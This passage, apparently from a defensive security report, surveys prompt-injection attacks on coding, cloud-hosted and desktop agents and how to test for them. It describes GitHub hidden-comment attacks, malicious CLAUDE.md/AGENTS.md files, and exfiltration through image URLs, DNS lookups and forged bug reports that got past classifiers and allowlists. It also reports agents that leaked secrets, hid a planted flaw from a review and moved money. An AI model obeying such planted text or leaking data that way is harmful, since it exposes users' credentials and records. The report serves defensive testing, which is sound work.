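Researchers publish the attacks that work. Khan writes that the injection succeeded in every test but doesn't say how many tests there were, and Guan names the three agents that leaked secrets but doesn't say whether the attack failed on any others. Readers can't calculate an attack success rate from such reports or tell whether the affected projects were typical.

Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments, mostly from June to September 2026, for hidden text addressed to AI agents. After reviewing the candidates by hand, they identified 43 attacks on other people's agents, about one in 3.3 million items. Nineteen tried to steal secrets, 16 tried to use the agent to benefit the attacker in some other way, and eight tried to forge its verdict, for instance to get an issue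 past a security check. One account posted 11 of the attacks, asking agents to promote its projects.

Many of the 43 attacks were tailored to their targets. Twenty-four addressed a particular agent that the project ran, usually its triage agent, and nine named that agent's tools or output fields, which the attackers must have looked up in the workflow. Four targeted the Gemini CLI repository, all after Google's December fix. Some attackers may have been researchers collecting bounties, but a successful test can still expose real secrets.

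The true number of attempts is probably higher. Nakibly and Babo looked only for text in HTML comments, so they would have missed attacks in visible titles, like those Khan and Guan demonstrated, and in the files of a pull request. Their data on comments also came from an archive that by August 2026 held only about 2% of the issues posted on GitHub.

The census does not show how many of the 43 attempts worked on their intended targets. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19% of them. Removing HTML comments before the model read the text cut this to zero, but it can also remove hidden comments that some projects use to coordinate their own agents. The census found 1,519 of these coordination markers, including 47 that recorded an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. Anyone who can comment could fake one. Nakibly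 and Babo saw no attacker copy a real marker, but they did not examine whether the software that reads the markers checks who wrote them. A project that relies on such markers can test this by posting one from an account with no privileges.

### Experiments in live workflows

Controlled experiments can record the failed attacks that case reports leave out. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) tested agents in real GitHub workflows. For each run, their program created a temporary repository, submitted an attack as an outsider would, and checked what the agent had done. They ran 11 attacks, five times each, on workflows built around agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. All the workflows were fully automatic, with nobody approving a run before it started.

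Some attacks reached the agents through the text of an issue or pull request. Others were in a configuration file, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, where a project's owners normally keep standing instructions for coding agents. An outsider's pull request can include a new version of this file. The workflow copies the proposed files onto the runner before the agent starts, so the agent's software loads the outsider's instructions as if the owners had written them.

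| Model | Attacks that worked from issue or pull request text | Attacks that worked from a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
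| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack delivered in pull request text, but every configuration-file attack succeeded against them, so a team that tested only pull request text would have missed the weakness. The wording of the attacks does not explain the gap. When Isbarov and colleagues delivered identical text both ways to the seven models that failed, it worked only from the configuration file in 10 of 14 comparisons. The choice of model matters too, since Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted every attack in the table. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested. With only five runs, an attack that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to about 43%.

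In one of the configuration-file attacks, the pull request added a security module with a deliberate flaw, along with a file that placed such code outside the reviewer's remit. Claude's review did not mention the flaw, which Claude had caught when the file was absent. The attack involved no stolen secret and no command. Both this attack and the token theft also worked five times out of five on GitLab and Hugging Face, two other sites that host code or models.

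#### What the defences cost

Isbarov and colleagues then tried several defences against nine of the attacks, and used five ordinary review tasks to check that the agent remained useful. A one-line setting that stops the workflow from leaving its GitHub token on the runner's disk blocked three attacks without making the agent less useful. Combining that setting with giving the agent fewer tools and removing Markdown files, the format of these configuration files, left two attacks working and made the agent fail one ordinary task. Refusing to review changes from people outside a trusted list stopped all nine, but a project that wants automatic reviews of outside contributions can't use that defence.

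Limiting the agent to giving advice stopped none of the nine attacks. The agent could no longer merge a change itself, but it still leaked secrets and overlooked planted flaws, and a maintainer who trusted its review might have merged the change anyway.

#### Where simulations went wrong

The same researchers checked whether simulated tools would have predicted these results. They compared 69 ways of attacking a workflow, 14 of which worked in live runs. AgentDojo wrongly predicted that ten of the 14 would fail, mostly because its simulated command line had no real credentials to find. It also wrongly predicted that eight of the 55 attacks that GitHub's infrastructure blocked would succeed. Two other simulators, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, predicted that every attack would fail, so they missed all 14 that worked. Their predictions still matched the live results more often than AgentDojo's did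 (79.7% against 73.9%), because most attacks fail. None of the three was designed for build automation, and a simulator that included the runner's files and network rules might do better.

### What a repository test has to examine

A tester can begin by listing everything an outsider can write: titles, descriptions, comments, hidden text and any file in a pull request, including the agent's own configuration. Build and test output also belongs on the list, because a contributor can change a test to print text for the agent to read. The adversarial test should deliver the raw text the agent receives, not the page a maintainer sees.

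Teams should separately check the automation token's permissions and what else the job can reach. Cline's token had few permissions, but the danger came from a cache that another job trusted. It helps to assume that the model does whatever the attacker wants, then work out what its job could reach, including other processes on the runner, shared storage and later jobs. Microsoft recommends the Agents Rule of Two, which says a workflow should never combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. A team can check most of this by reading the workflow file, without running any attacks.

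The timing of human review also matters. Approval before the agent starts can prevent an attack if the reviewer sees the planted text, but Isbarov and colleagues point out that a mistaken approval removes that protection entirely. Review of the finished pull request comes too late to stop a leak. Cline required a maintainer's approval in its production release process, but someone used the stolen npm token to publish without going through that process. Testers should therefore note what the agent can do before each approval and whether its credentials work anywhere that doesn't require approval.

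Finally, the test has to cover the effects on people who use the software. Microsoft describes an outsider who got a triage agent to open a pull request that added hidden code to a project's documentation. If a maintainer had merged it, the code could have stolen visitors' login sessions. The repository was a copy of a major project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was using it for practice. To check for this kind of damage, a team can place a harmless marker where the agent's job can write and see whether it turns up in a test release. Given Cline's experience, the team should also rehearse revoking its credentials and confirm that the old ones no longer work.

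Promptfoo, a tool for testing AI systems, has a public list that covers much of this ground. Promptfoo's *Coding Agent Plugins* describes 13 types of test, and Promptfoo's *How to Red Team Coding Agents* suggests starting with five:

- hostile text in the repository;
- instructions in the output of commands;
- secrets in the agent's environment;
- attempts to read files outside the project;
- tampering with the project's tests so that bad work passes.

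The other eight include unauthorised network requests and changes to the automation that leak data only after the test has ended. Promptfoo plants fake secrets and looks for them in commands, logs and changed files as well as in the agent's answer. It recommends a fresh copy of the repository for every test, since leftovers from one attack could make the next look successful. The UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI* is narrower. It pairs a bug to fix with a hidden instruction and scores whether the agent resists the instruction, detects it and still fixes the bug.

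The cases show gaps in Promptfoo's list. It has no test type specifically for a reviewer that overlooks a planted flaw or a triage agent that issues a forged verdict. The tool also skips encoded or disguised versions of its attacks, because the encoding would garble the fake secrets it searches for, but Nakibly and Babo found an attacker who posted the same request twice, disguised the second time. Testing on a prepared copy of the code also does not show what the project's real token can do or which jobs share a cache. To find that out, a team has to run its own workflow in a disposable repository with the same settings and fake credentials.

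## Reported attacks on agents hosted in the cloud

Many companies use agents that run on a provider's servers, such as Microsoft's or Salesforce's. Connectors let these agents read, and sometimes change, the company's mail, documents, support tickets or customer records. An agent acts with the permissions of the employee who made the request, or under a service identity, an account that belongs to software instead of a person. Some agents start work when a new record arrives, so nobody may be watching.

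Strangers can write to many of the same systems by sending an email or filling in a web form. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) finds that EchoLeak, the first case below, combines private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. Zhao and colleagues studied the same combination in tool chains. An office agent needs private data and untrusted text to do its job, so providers have mostly tried to block the ways to send data out. Researchers carried out all the attacks described below.

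### An unread email to Copilot

In January 2025, the research group Aim Labs reported a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. An outsider sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary business, and the employee doesn't have to open it. When the employee later asks Copilot a question about work, Copilot searches for relevant material, retrieves the attacker's email along with internal files, and follows the instructions planted in the email.

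Copilot could read everything the employee could read, but it could not send email. Its answer included an image whose web address contained the stolen data, and the employee's software sent that data out when it tried to load the image. The attack got past Microsoft's classifier meant to catch injections, its filter meant to remove outside links from answers, and its list of approved domains for images. The list failed because one approved domain belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch pages from other sites on request. A test therefore has to check what each approved service will do for an outsider, as well as which domains are on the list.

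Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and customers had nothing to install. Cycode lists the attack among the incidents of 2025, but Microsoft knew of no exploitation against customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), although both describe a flaw that needs no privileges or user action.

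On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, found by Cato AI Labs. They also start with an unread email. According to *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), the attacks sent data out through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that got past a documented block on outgoing traffic. Microsoft patched the three between 17 September and 15 November. Cato knows of no real-world use of the attacks, although the headline of *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls ReLeak a "campaign".

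*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cato's researchers conclude "too little progress has been made". Cato sells AI security products and so benefits from this view. Still, a stranger's email could again make Copilot leak data more than a year after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak.

### One public form, three ways out

Salesforce's Agentforce is a platform for agents that work with customer records. Many companies put a Salesforce form on their website for prospective customers, and whatever a visitor types goes into the sales database. Three security companies have used this form to plant text for an agent to read.

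| Case | Found by | How the data could leave | Salesforce's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak, 2025 | Noma Security | A web address on an expired domain that Salesforce still trusted | Recovered the domain and enforced a list of trusted addresses |
| PipeLeak, April 2026 | Capsule Security | An email sent by the agent | Fixed the reported scenario and made human confirmation the default for email actions |
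| SalesBleed, September 2026 | Zenity | A DNS lookup, which finds the network address for a domain name | Closed the gap in its link filter |

Noma reported ForcedLeak, an indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce, on 28 July 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025). Nudge Security's *ForcedLeak indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce* (2025) explains that the planted text did nothing until an employee used the agent normally. An attacker could have acquired the expired domain. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* describes the repair. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) gives details of PipeLeak, and Claw Times covers Salesforce's response.

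SalesBleed bypassed the trusted-address control that Salesforce had strengthened after ForcedLeak, and the attacker did not need to log in to the target's Salesforce system. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that Zenity told Salesforce about the attack in June and that Salesforce completed the fix on 18 August.

All three repairs mainly addressed how data leaves the system, which is understandable because the form has to accept text from strangers. But Zenity points out that its attack asked only for company names and deal sizes, while the agent's query tool typically also reached accounts and contacts. Restricting that tool would reduce the damage from any attack through the form, including one that sends data out by a route nobody has found yet. Testers should also keep attacking through the form after each repair and vary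 the route they use to get data out, since replaying ForcedLeak exactly would not have revealed SalesBleed.

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's platform for companies to build their own agents, had a similar flaw called ShareLeak. Text in a SharePoint form could make an agent send customer data to an attacker's email address. Microsoft patched the flaw on 15 January 2026. Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks* notes that the platform's defences "detected but did not block data exfiltration", so a test that counted alerts as successful defences would have wrongly recorded the attack as stopped.

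Attackers may also have goals other than stealing data. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a simple injection that made a Copilot Studio agent leak credit card details and book a trip for $0. The forbidden actions in a test should therefore include changing prices and records.

### A leak from the provider's own servers

In EchoLeak, the data leaked when the employee's software displayed Copilot's answer. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an attack that didn't require anything to appear on the user's screen. It targeted Deep Research, a mode of ChatGPT that gathers material for reports and can read a user's Gmail. When the user asked it to research the day's email, the agent read a genuine message containing an employee's personal details, along with an attacker's email containing hidden text. It then opened a web address that carried those details to the attacker.

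The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company's web gateway and the monitoring software on its computers would have had no traffic to inspect. Images in ChatGPT's replies are subject to limits, but Radware found no comparable restriction on which addresses the agent could open.

Radware reports that the final version of the attack succeeded every time in repeated tests but doesn't say how many tests it ran. The agent refused the researchers' first attempts, and some later versions worked only occasionally. The researchers improved the attack by studying the agent's tools and the parts of its reasoning that it displayed.

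Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware, which sells protection for agents, says the same pattern applies to other connectors, including calendars, shared drives and customer databases, but it demonstrated the attack only through Gmail.

### Attacks that don't need an injection

ServiceNow sells a platform that companies use for IT support and other internal services. On 23 October 2025, AppOmni, a company that secures business software, reported a flaw in the ServiceNow platform called BodySnatcher. The connections that ServiceNow provided for outside AI agents used the same secret for every customer. Anyone who knew the secret could impersonate a user by giving that user's email address, with no password or second login step.

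AppOmni's researcher considers the risk from these two faults alone fairly small. An attacker could, for example, send support staff a misleading message in someone else's name. But ServiceNow also supplied an example agent that could create records in any table. Posing as an administrator, the researcher got this agent to create an account with full administrative rights. The request appeared to come from someone entitled to make it, so the researcher didn't have to trick the model. A test that used only prompt injections would have missed this flaw.

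ServiceNow fixed the flaw within a week and removed the example agent. Customers who ran their own copies of the software had to update them. Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) covered the public disclosure in January. AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. The official record, which TechInformed quotes, describes it as a flaw that let one user impersonate another. Impersonation was an old kind of fault, but the agent made it much more damaging.

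Unit 42's *Double Agents* examines the permissions that Google's Vertex AI platform gave agents by default. Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a malicious agent and deployed it in its own project. The agent obtained the credentials of its default service identity, which could read all the data in the project's cloud storage, whether or not the agent's task required it. The credentials also gave access to some of Google's private software repositories.

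Google revised its documentation and recommended that customers replace the default identity with their own service account, which should have only the permissions the agent needs. It also confirmed that existing controls prevent the default identity from altering production software images, a change that could have affected other customers. Unit 42 wrote the malicious agent itself, so the experiment shows what such an agent could reach but not how an outsider would take one over. In *Double Agent*, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) found that default settings on Vertex AI let insiders with few privileges take over more powerful service identities.

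These cases fit the experience of SRLabs, a security consultancy. Its *AI Security* says that the easiest way into the AI systems the firm has tested "has been ordinary", such as a debugging page left on, a service account with too many privileges, or an identity token that the assistant should not have held. In the one case it describes, the testers got from a public assistant's debugging page to administrative credentials and then to the assistant's identity tokens without touching the model.

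SRLabs cautions that this is "One case, not a population" and that it has not yet completed a study of how common such faults are. Its method also affects what it finds first, because it checks configuration and identity before attacking the model. That order still makes sense for most teams, because looking for an exposed debugging page takes little time and an attacker who gets in that way doesn't need a prompt injection.

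### The Palo Alto Networks comparison

Knowing what an agent can do should also help testers choose better attacks on the model. In *Beyond Jailbreaks* (2026), for example, Palo Alto Networks used its own red-teaming product on a financial assistant it had built for internal research. The assistant could verify users, check balances, withdraw money and run database queries.

A scan with a standard attack list gave the assistant a risk score of 11 out of 100, which the product labels low. In another scan, a profiling agent first questioned the assistant about its tools, database and restrictions, and the product then wrote attacks tailored to it. This scan gave a score of 71, which the product labels high. One attack succeeded on the fifth attempt. The assistant then reported moving $440,000 across 88 accounts, and the logs showed that it had changed balances. Another attack obtained the financial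 records of three other users.

Palo Alto Networks was demonstrating a product it sells, on one agent that it built. It attributes the higher score to "system awareness and persistent adaptive attempts", so at least two things changed between the scans. It does not say how many attempts each scan made or how it calculates the score. The scores use the company's own scale, so they can't be compared with attack success rates such as CAISI's.

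The low score of 11 is also odd given the results from the standard list. About 20% of the prompt injections worked, as did 51.9% of the attempts to learn about the assistant's tools and all the attempts to extract the system prompt. The assistant blocked every attempt to obtain harmful content, which may have lowered the score. A buyer who saw only the score would not know that some of the injections had worked.

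Four scans with the same number of attempts and the same scoring could separate the two explanations. Two would use attacks written with knowledge of the tools, and two would use generic attacks. In each pair, only one scan would revise its attacks after a failure. The attacks that Palo Alto Networks describes also came from someone talking to the assistant, so they don't show how the assistant would handle hostile text in an email or a customer record.

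Its argument that the standard list could not test for unauthorised withdrawals doesn't depend on the scores, because the list had no information about the withdrawal tool. A team testing its own agent can read the agent's tools from the configuration, so it doesn't need a profiler to discover them.

### Connectors, identities and ways out

A cloud test can start with the connectors. For each one, the team should find out who outside the company can write to the source and whether that text reaches the model. A simple way to check is to place a harmless marker in an email, a form and a calendar invitation. The team should then test the connectors both separately and together.

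To check identities, the team compares what the agent needs with what its account can do. In a hypothetical example from SRLabs, a support assistant needs to read one user's ticket and the public help articles, but can also read every ticket in the company and manage user accounts. Testers can log in as an employee with few privileges and ask such an agent for something that its account may see but the employee's may not. They should also check how each other system proves which user it is acting for. AppOmni recommends requiring a second login step to link accounts, approving agents before use and removing unused ones.

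Separation matters between users in the same company as well as between customers. A team can set up two test organisations on the same platform, plant a unique fake record in one and try to retrieve it from the other. It can repeat the test with two users in one organisation, and check whether text from one user's session affects the other's through shared memory.

To test outgoing channels, the team needs a list of everything that can trigger an outbound request, including images, links, saved files, code, email, web browsing and DNS lookups. The team can then plant fake data and try to send it to a server it controls. Monitoring that server is important because, as ShadowLeak showed, the traffic may never pass through the company's own network equipment.

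The agent's logs also need testing. SRLabs says that a network monitor can record what crossed a boundary, but only the software that calls the model can record which tool the agent used and with what arguments. SRLabs also checks whether the record includes identities and remains after someone deletes the agent. A team could stage a leak of fake data and ask a colleague who did not see it to reconstruct what happened from the logs alone.

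### Testing a platform someone else owns

A customer can usually test its own agents, accounts, forms and data, but can see only part of the surrounding system. Lakera's *Agent Discovery* describes a product that lists a company's agents on platforms including Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud, Copilot Studio and Agentforce. The detail the product gives about each agent depends on what the platform's interfaces expose, and it marks what it could not assess. Lakera says the list usually includes agents that the security team did not know about, so even a partial list may be useful before a test.

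Customers cannot see some faults. The BodySnatcher attack launched agents through a workflow that ServiceNow blocked customers from opening in its design tool, and AppOmni's researcher had to infer what some of the hidden code did. Most companies would not make that effort for software they rent. Providers can also change an agent without notice, as OpenAI did when it fixed ShadowLeak. Customers should therefore date their test results and repeat important tests even if they have changed nothing.

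A customer's contract and the provider's rules determine what it may test, so it should check both first. Permission to attack its own agent does not extend to the shared service or another customer's data. A test can easily cross this boundary by accident. For example, Unit 42 started with an agent in its own project and obtained credentials that gave access to Google's private repositories. A team planning a similar test should agree limits with the provider beforehand, and stop as soon as a credential gives access to something that belongs to someone else. It can report flaws in the provider's part of the system through a disclosure programme, as Radware did with ShadowLeak.

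A customer has to ask the provider for evidence about the parts it can't test. Useful questions include whether customers share any secrets, who has tested the separation between customers, what the logs record and whether the provider announces security fixes. SRLabs tests from three positions: as an ordinary user, with knowledge of the prompts and tools, and with full access to the code. Customers of a hosted platform rarely get full access to the code, so a clean result from outside testing is limited evidence that the agent is secure, as with Claude Code GitHub Action.

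## Reported attacks and tests on agents that run on a user's computer

An agent on a user's computer can often reach nearly everything the user can. A browser agent clicks and types in a browser where the user may already be logged in to email and a bank. An agent that operates the screen can use any program on the machine. A coding assistant reads a developer's files and runs commands in the developer's session. If an attacker hijacks one of these agents, the harmful action comes from the user's account on the user's machine, so security software may not block it.

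Suppose a user asks an agent to install an unfamiliar program by following the advice on a forum. One reply gives the correct steps but adds one that damages the computer. The user wants the agent to follow instructions from that page, so the agent can't avoid the harmful step by ignoring every instruction there.

### Starting a harmful task and finishing it

*RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on cases like this one. It connects a virtual Ubuntu computer to copies of a forum, a chat service and a file-sharing site, and lets the attacker write only where an ordinary user could. Its 864 cases pair nine user tasks with 24 attacker goals, with four versions of each pair. Programs check whether each attack had its intended effect, and a language model judges whether the agent tried to carry it out.

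The agent running GPT-4o tried to carry out the attack in 92.5% of cases and succeeded in 66.2%. The gap between attempts and successes was widest when the attacker wanted files from the user's computer. In the forum cases with that goal, the agent tried in 88% of cases and never succeeded. Each case ran three times and one success was enough to count, so these are not rates per run.

*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) cites a similar gap in WASP, a 2025 benchmark for web agents. Attacks diverted Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 58.3% of cases, but across all the models tested, attackers reached their final goal in only 0% to 17% of cases. *OS-Harm* (Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues, 2025) has 150 tasks for programs such as an email client and a code editor, covering misuse by the user, prompt injection and the agent's own misbehaviour. It uses a language model as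 the judge, which an injection could mislead. The attempt rates in RedTeamCUA have the same weakness.

An agent may fail to complete an attack because it gets lost, but that protection ends when a more capable model replaces it. Liao and colleagues showed this on 50 tasks in which the agent started from the user's request and had to find the planted text itself. The table gives the results for four Claude models.

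| Model | Never reached the text | Ignored it | Detected it | Tried and failed | Completed the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 25 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 24 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 38 of 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 of 50 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet avoided 25 attacks, but in 22 of those cases it had got lost or failed partway through the task. Opus 4.5 rarely had such trouble, and 83% of the attacks on it succeeded. Opus 4.6 was at least as capable, but it recognised half of the attacks. All four models are now superseded. The researchers chose these 50 tasks because they had produced the most successful attacks earlier, so the success rates are far higher than a typical attack would achieve. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, about 3% of attempts on screen-operating agents succeeded.

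A tester can tell whether an agent resisted an attack or simply failed to reach it by running each case twice, once from the user's request and once with the agent already at the planted text. On the same 50 tasks, attacks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 50% of the time when it started from the user's request and 100% of the time when it started at the planted text. The 50% figure is closer to the present risk, while the 100% figure is a better guide to the risk once the agent gets better at navigating.

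### Why results for browser agents disagree

Developers have reported large improvements in browser agents' resistance to attacks. According to Saban, Anthropic's March 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 reports that attackers who could try repeatedly succeeded in 1.29% of browser scenarios, down from 49.36% for Sonnet 4.5. Adding safeguards to a single model, Opus 4.6, had a much smaller effect in Anthropic's graphical-interface tests than this change between models.

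Attack success rates can depend more on the test than on the model. Saban also cites Anthropic's 2025 figure of about 1% for Opus 4.5 in a browser, but the same model completed 83% of the attacks in Liao and colleagues' selected tasks. When OpenAI strengthened its Atlas browser in December 2025, it wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully solved".

Saban tested whether attacks described in earlier papers still worked on newer models. He built eight mock websites, including a bank, a shop and an email service, and wrote 56 attacks by hand. Of the benchmark's 793 runs, 564 are single-step tests on older models. On multi-step tasks, no attack succeeded in 140 runs against Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.6%. He had excluded 18 other runs, two of which counted as successes, because a bank balance used for scoring had changed partway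 through.

Saban attributes the high rates in earlier papers mainly to automated optimisation, which produces odd wording that safety training doesn't cover. His evidence is indirect. A simple automated attacker he tried also failed in all 100 runs, but it had only five tries per case. The earlier papers also tested older models, some of which their developers have withdrawn, so better models could explain much of the difference. Four of the six papers he audited used both a withdrawn model and attack text that the researchers never released, so nobody can now repeat their main results.

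The same two models did much worse when Saban gave them malicious skill files, documents of instructions that a coding agent loads at the start of a session. The most successful attack on Sonnet 4.6 worked in all 40 runs, and the most successful on GPT-5.4 worked in 79 of 100. Two other attacks on Sonnet 4.6 failed in all 80 runs, so the result depended on the attack even when the entry point was the same.

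Saban concludes that developers have protected browsing better than coding. This may be true, but a skill file also differs from a web page in that its purpose is to tell the agent what to do. Liao and colleagues also wrote their attacks by hand, and half of them worked on Opus 4.6 in tasks where the user wanted the agent to follow advice from a page. Saban's browser tasks mostly gave the agent no reason to take instructions from the site. An agent may therefore be most vulnerable where it expects legitimate instructions. However, Sonnet 4.6 still resisted in a handful of runs in which its system prompt told it to follow notices on the page, which counts against this explanation.

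Live websites also contain hidden instructions. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) collected 32,187 examples from them between September 2025 and September 2026, and paired each page with a copy that lacked the injection. It used the pairs to test whether 16 models could detect injections, and even the leading models raised many false alarms. The dataset provides realistic text for a browser test, but it doesn't measure how often agents obey it.

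### Agentjacking

In June 2026, the security company Tenet demonstrated an attack on coding agents that starts with a fake bug report. Many websites use the service Sentry to collect reports when their software fails. A site sends its reports with a key that anyone can read in the site's code, so an outsider can use that key to send a false report. *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (Tenet Security, 2026) reports that when a developer then asks an agent to fix the reported errors, the agent reads the false report through Sentry's MCP server, mistakes the planted text for repair advice and runs the attacker's code.

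The code runs with the developer's permissions, so it can reach cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories. Tenet says the attack worked on Claude Code and Cursor. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* also lists Codex and gives a success rate of 85% in controlled tests, but not the number of attempts. The agents ran the code even when they had been instructed to ignore untrusted data.

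Tenet found 2,388 exposed organisations, which Hackread's *Agentjacking* explains were those whose Sentry keys Tenet could find. Sentry intends those keys to be public, so the figure counts organisations that could receive a false report, and some of them may have no agent that reads one. The more than 100 agents that Tenet saw act on planted errors are better evidence of the danger. They were at organisations ranging from Fortune 500 companies to independent developers. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* describes this as compromising several large companies, but the code that ran was a package that Tenet had made for the test.

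Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June. Sentry declined to fix the underlying cause, which it called "technically not defensible". It instead added a filter that blocks one piece of text, so a reworded report might still get through. Sentry has a point, since an error tracker has to accept reports from software running on strangers' computers. The company that connects an agent to those reports is better placed to limit what the agent can do after reading them.

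Tenet presented a related attack, Ghostjacking, at the DEF CON security conference on 9 August. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* explains that the planted text reaches the agent in the log of a request that a firewall has blocked. The attack worked on Claude Code nine times out of ten in a set-up that Cloudflare recommends, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*. With only ten attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. Tenet sells protection against rogue agents, so it benefits from alarming results, but both attacks use an entry point that many teams would overlook. Outsiders can write parts of error reports and security logs, which people think of as records made by their own systems.

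### AutoJack

On 18 June, Microsoft (2026) published a different kind of attack, this one on AutoGen Studio, a tool from its researchers for building and trying out agents. The tool ran a control service on the developer's computer that could start other programs and accepted connections from that computer without a login. If a browsing agent on the same computer opened an attacker's web page, code in the page could connect to the service and start a program under the developer's account.

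The agent only had to open the page for the attack to work, without following any further instructions. A test that checked whether the model obeyed planted text could therefore have recorded a pass while the attacker's program was running.

AutoGen Studio's maintainers changed the service to require authentication and stop accepting commands from incoming requests. Microsoft says the vulnerable code was never in a release on PyPI, the public site for Python packages, but The Hacker News (2026) found it in two pre-release versions there, which developers get only if they specifically request them. Neither had been withdrawn when the article appeared, and PyPI had no corrected version. Microsoft reported no use of the attack outside its own research.

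The attacks in the two June disclosures also differ in how visible they are to security software. Microsoft expects monitoring tools on the computer to notice AutoJack because AutoGen Studio starts a program that it would not normally start. Tenet says such tools miss Agentjacking because the agent has permission to take every action in the attack. Both companies sell security products, but their claims are compatible. Coding agents routinely run unfamiliar commands, so an attacker's command may not stand out.

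### Personal agents

OpenClaw, the autonomous agent that someone secretly added to a release of Cline, can use a browser, a mailbox, chat accounts and payments together. For *LivePI*, Zhao and colleagues ran it on a rented server with a live browser and test accounts on Gmail, WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram. They added a folder of invented private data and a real cryptocurrency wallet holding a limited sum. They counted an attack as successful only if the planted text changed what the agent did and the attacker's goal was met.

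The real wallet is useful because its payments go through any checks the payment system has, while a simulated payment shows only that the agent called a tool. The small balance limits the loss. A team testing its own agent could do the same with a prepaid card.

*Conartist* (2026), which studies multi-step attacks, also uses OpenClaw, along with 24 of the RedTeamCUA forum cases. It records whether the user's task succeeds and how the agent responds to the planted text at each step.

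### What an endpoint test has to examine

#### Text, images and project files

Testers should try planted text and planted images separately. In a small experiment by Saban, Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4 attempted the attacker's task in one of 30 runs with false pop-up windows and in five of 20 runs with text within the page. Most of those five attempts went no further because the test site required a login the agent didn't have. A user's browser might have had that login saved.

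A coding agent may also read an outsider's text before the user types anything. *The one about AI guardrails, container escapes, and supply-chain trust* (Maher, 2026) describes research by the monitoring company Datadog in which a project's files configured the tools that Codex connected to. The test should therefore begin when the user opens the project, because a log that starts with the first request would omit this stage.

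#### Local services, credentials and the sandbox

AutoJack shows why testers need a list of the services running on the machine, including databases and debugging tools that developers leave without a password because only local programs can reach them. Testers can then check which of these services the agent's browser can contact. The list should also include browser extensions and connected MCP servers.

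To test for credential theft, the team can put fake keys where real ones are normally stored, such as configuration files and saved browser sessions, and watch for anyone using them. It should also check whether the sandbox covers every route to the credentials, including tools the user has added, which Codex's sandbox does not restrict. Microsoft recommends running the agent's browser under a separate user account, in a container or in a virtual machine. A tester can check this separation without the model by trying to read the developer's files from that account, container or virtual machine.

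Detection tools need testing on the same machine. The best detector Liao and colleagues tried found only 30% of the injections in their 50 high-risk tasks. A company can stage a harmless version of each attack with its normal monitoring on, and see which ones produce an alert and whether anybody responds.

#### Approval prompts and the people who read them

Many agents ask the user for approval before doing something important. Liao and colleagues measured how much this might help in Operator, a screen-operating agent that OpenAI released in 2025. Across the main benchmark, attacks succeeded in 30.9% of cases if the user approved everything, and in 7.6% if the user refused whenever a check appeared during the attack. The experiment had no real users. The first figure assumes a user who pays no attention and the second assumes one who pays perfect attention, so most people would fall somewhere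 between.

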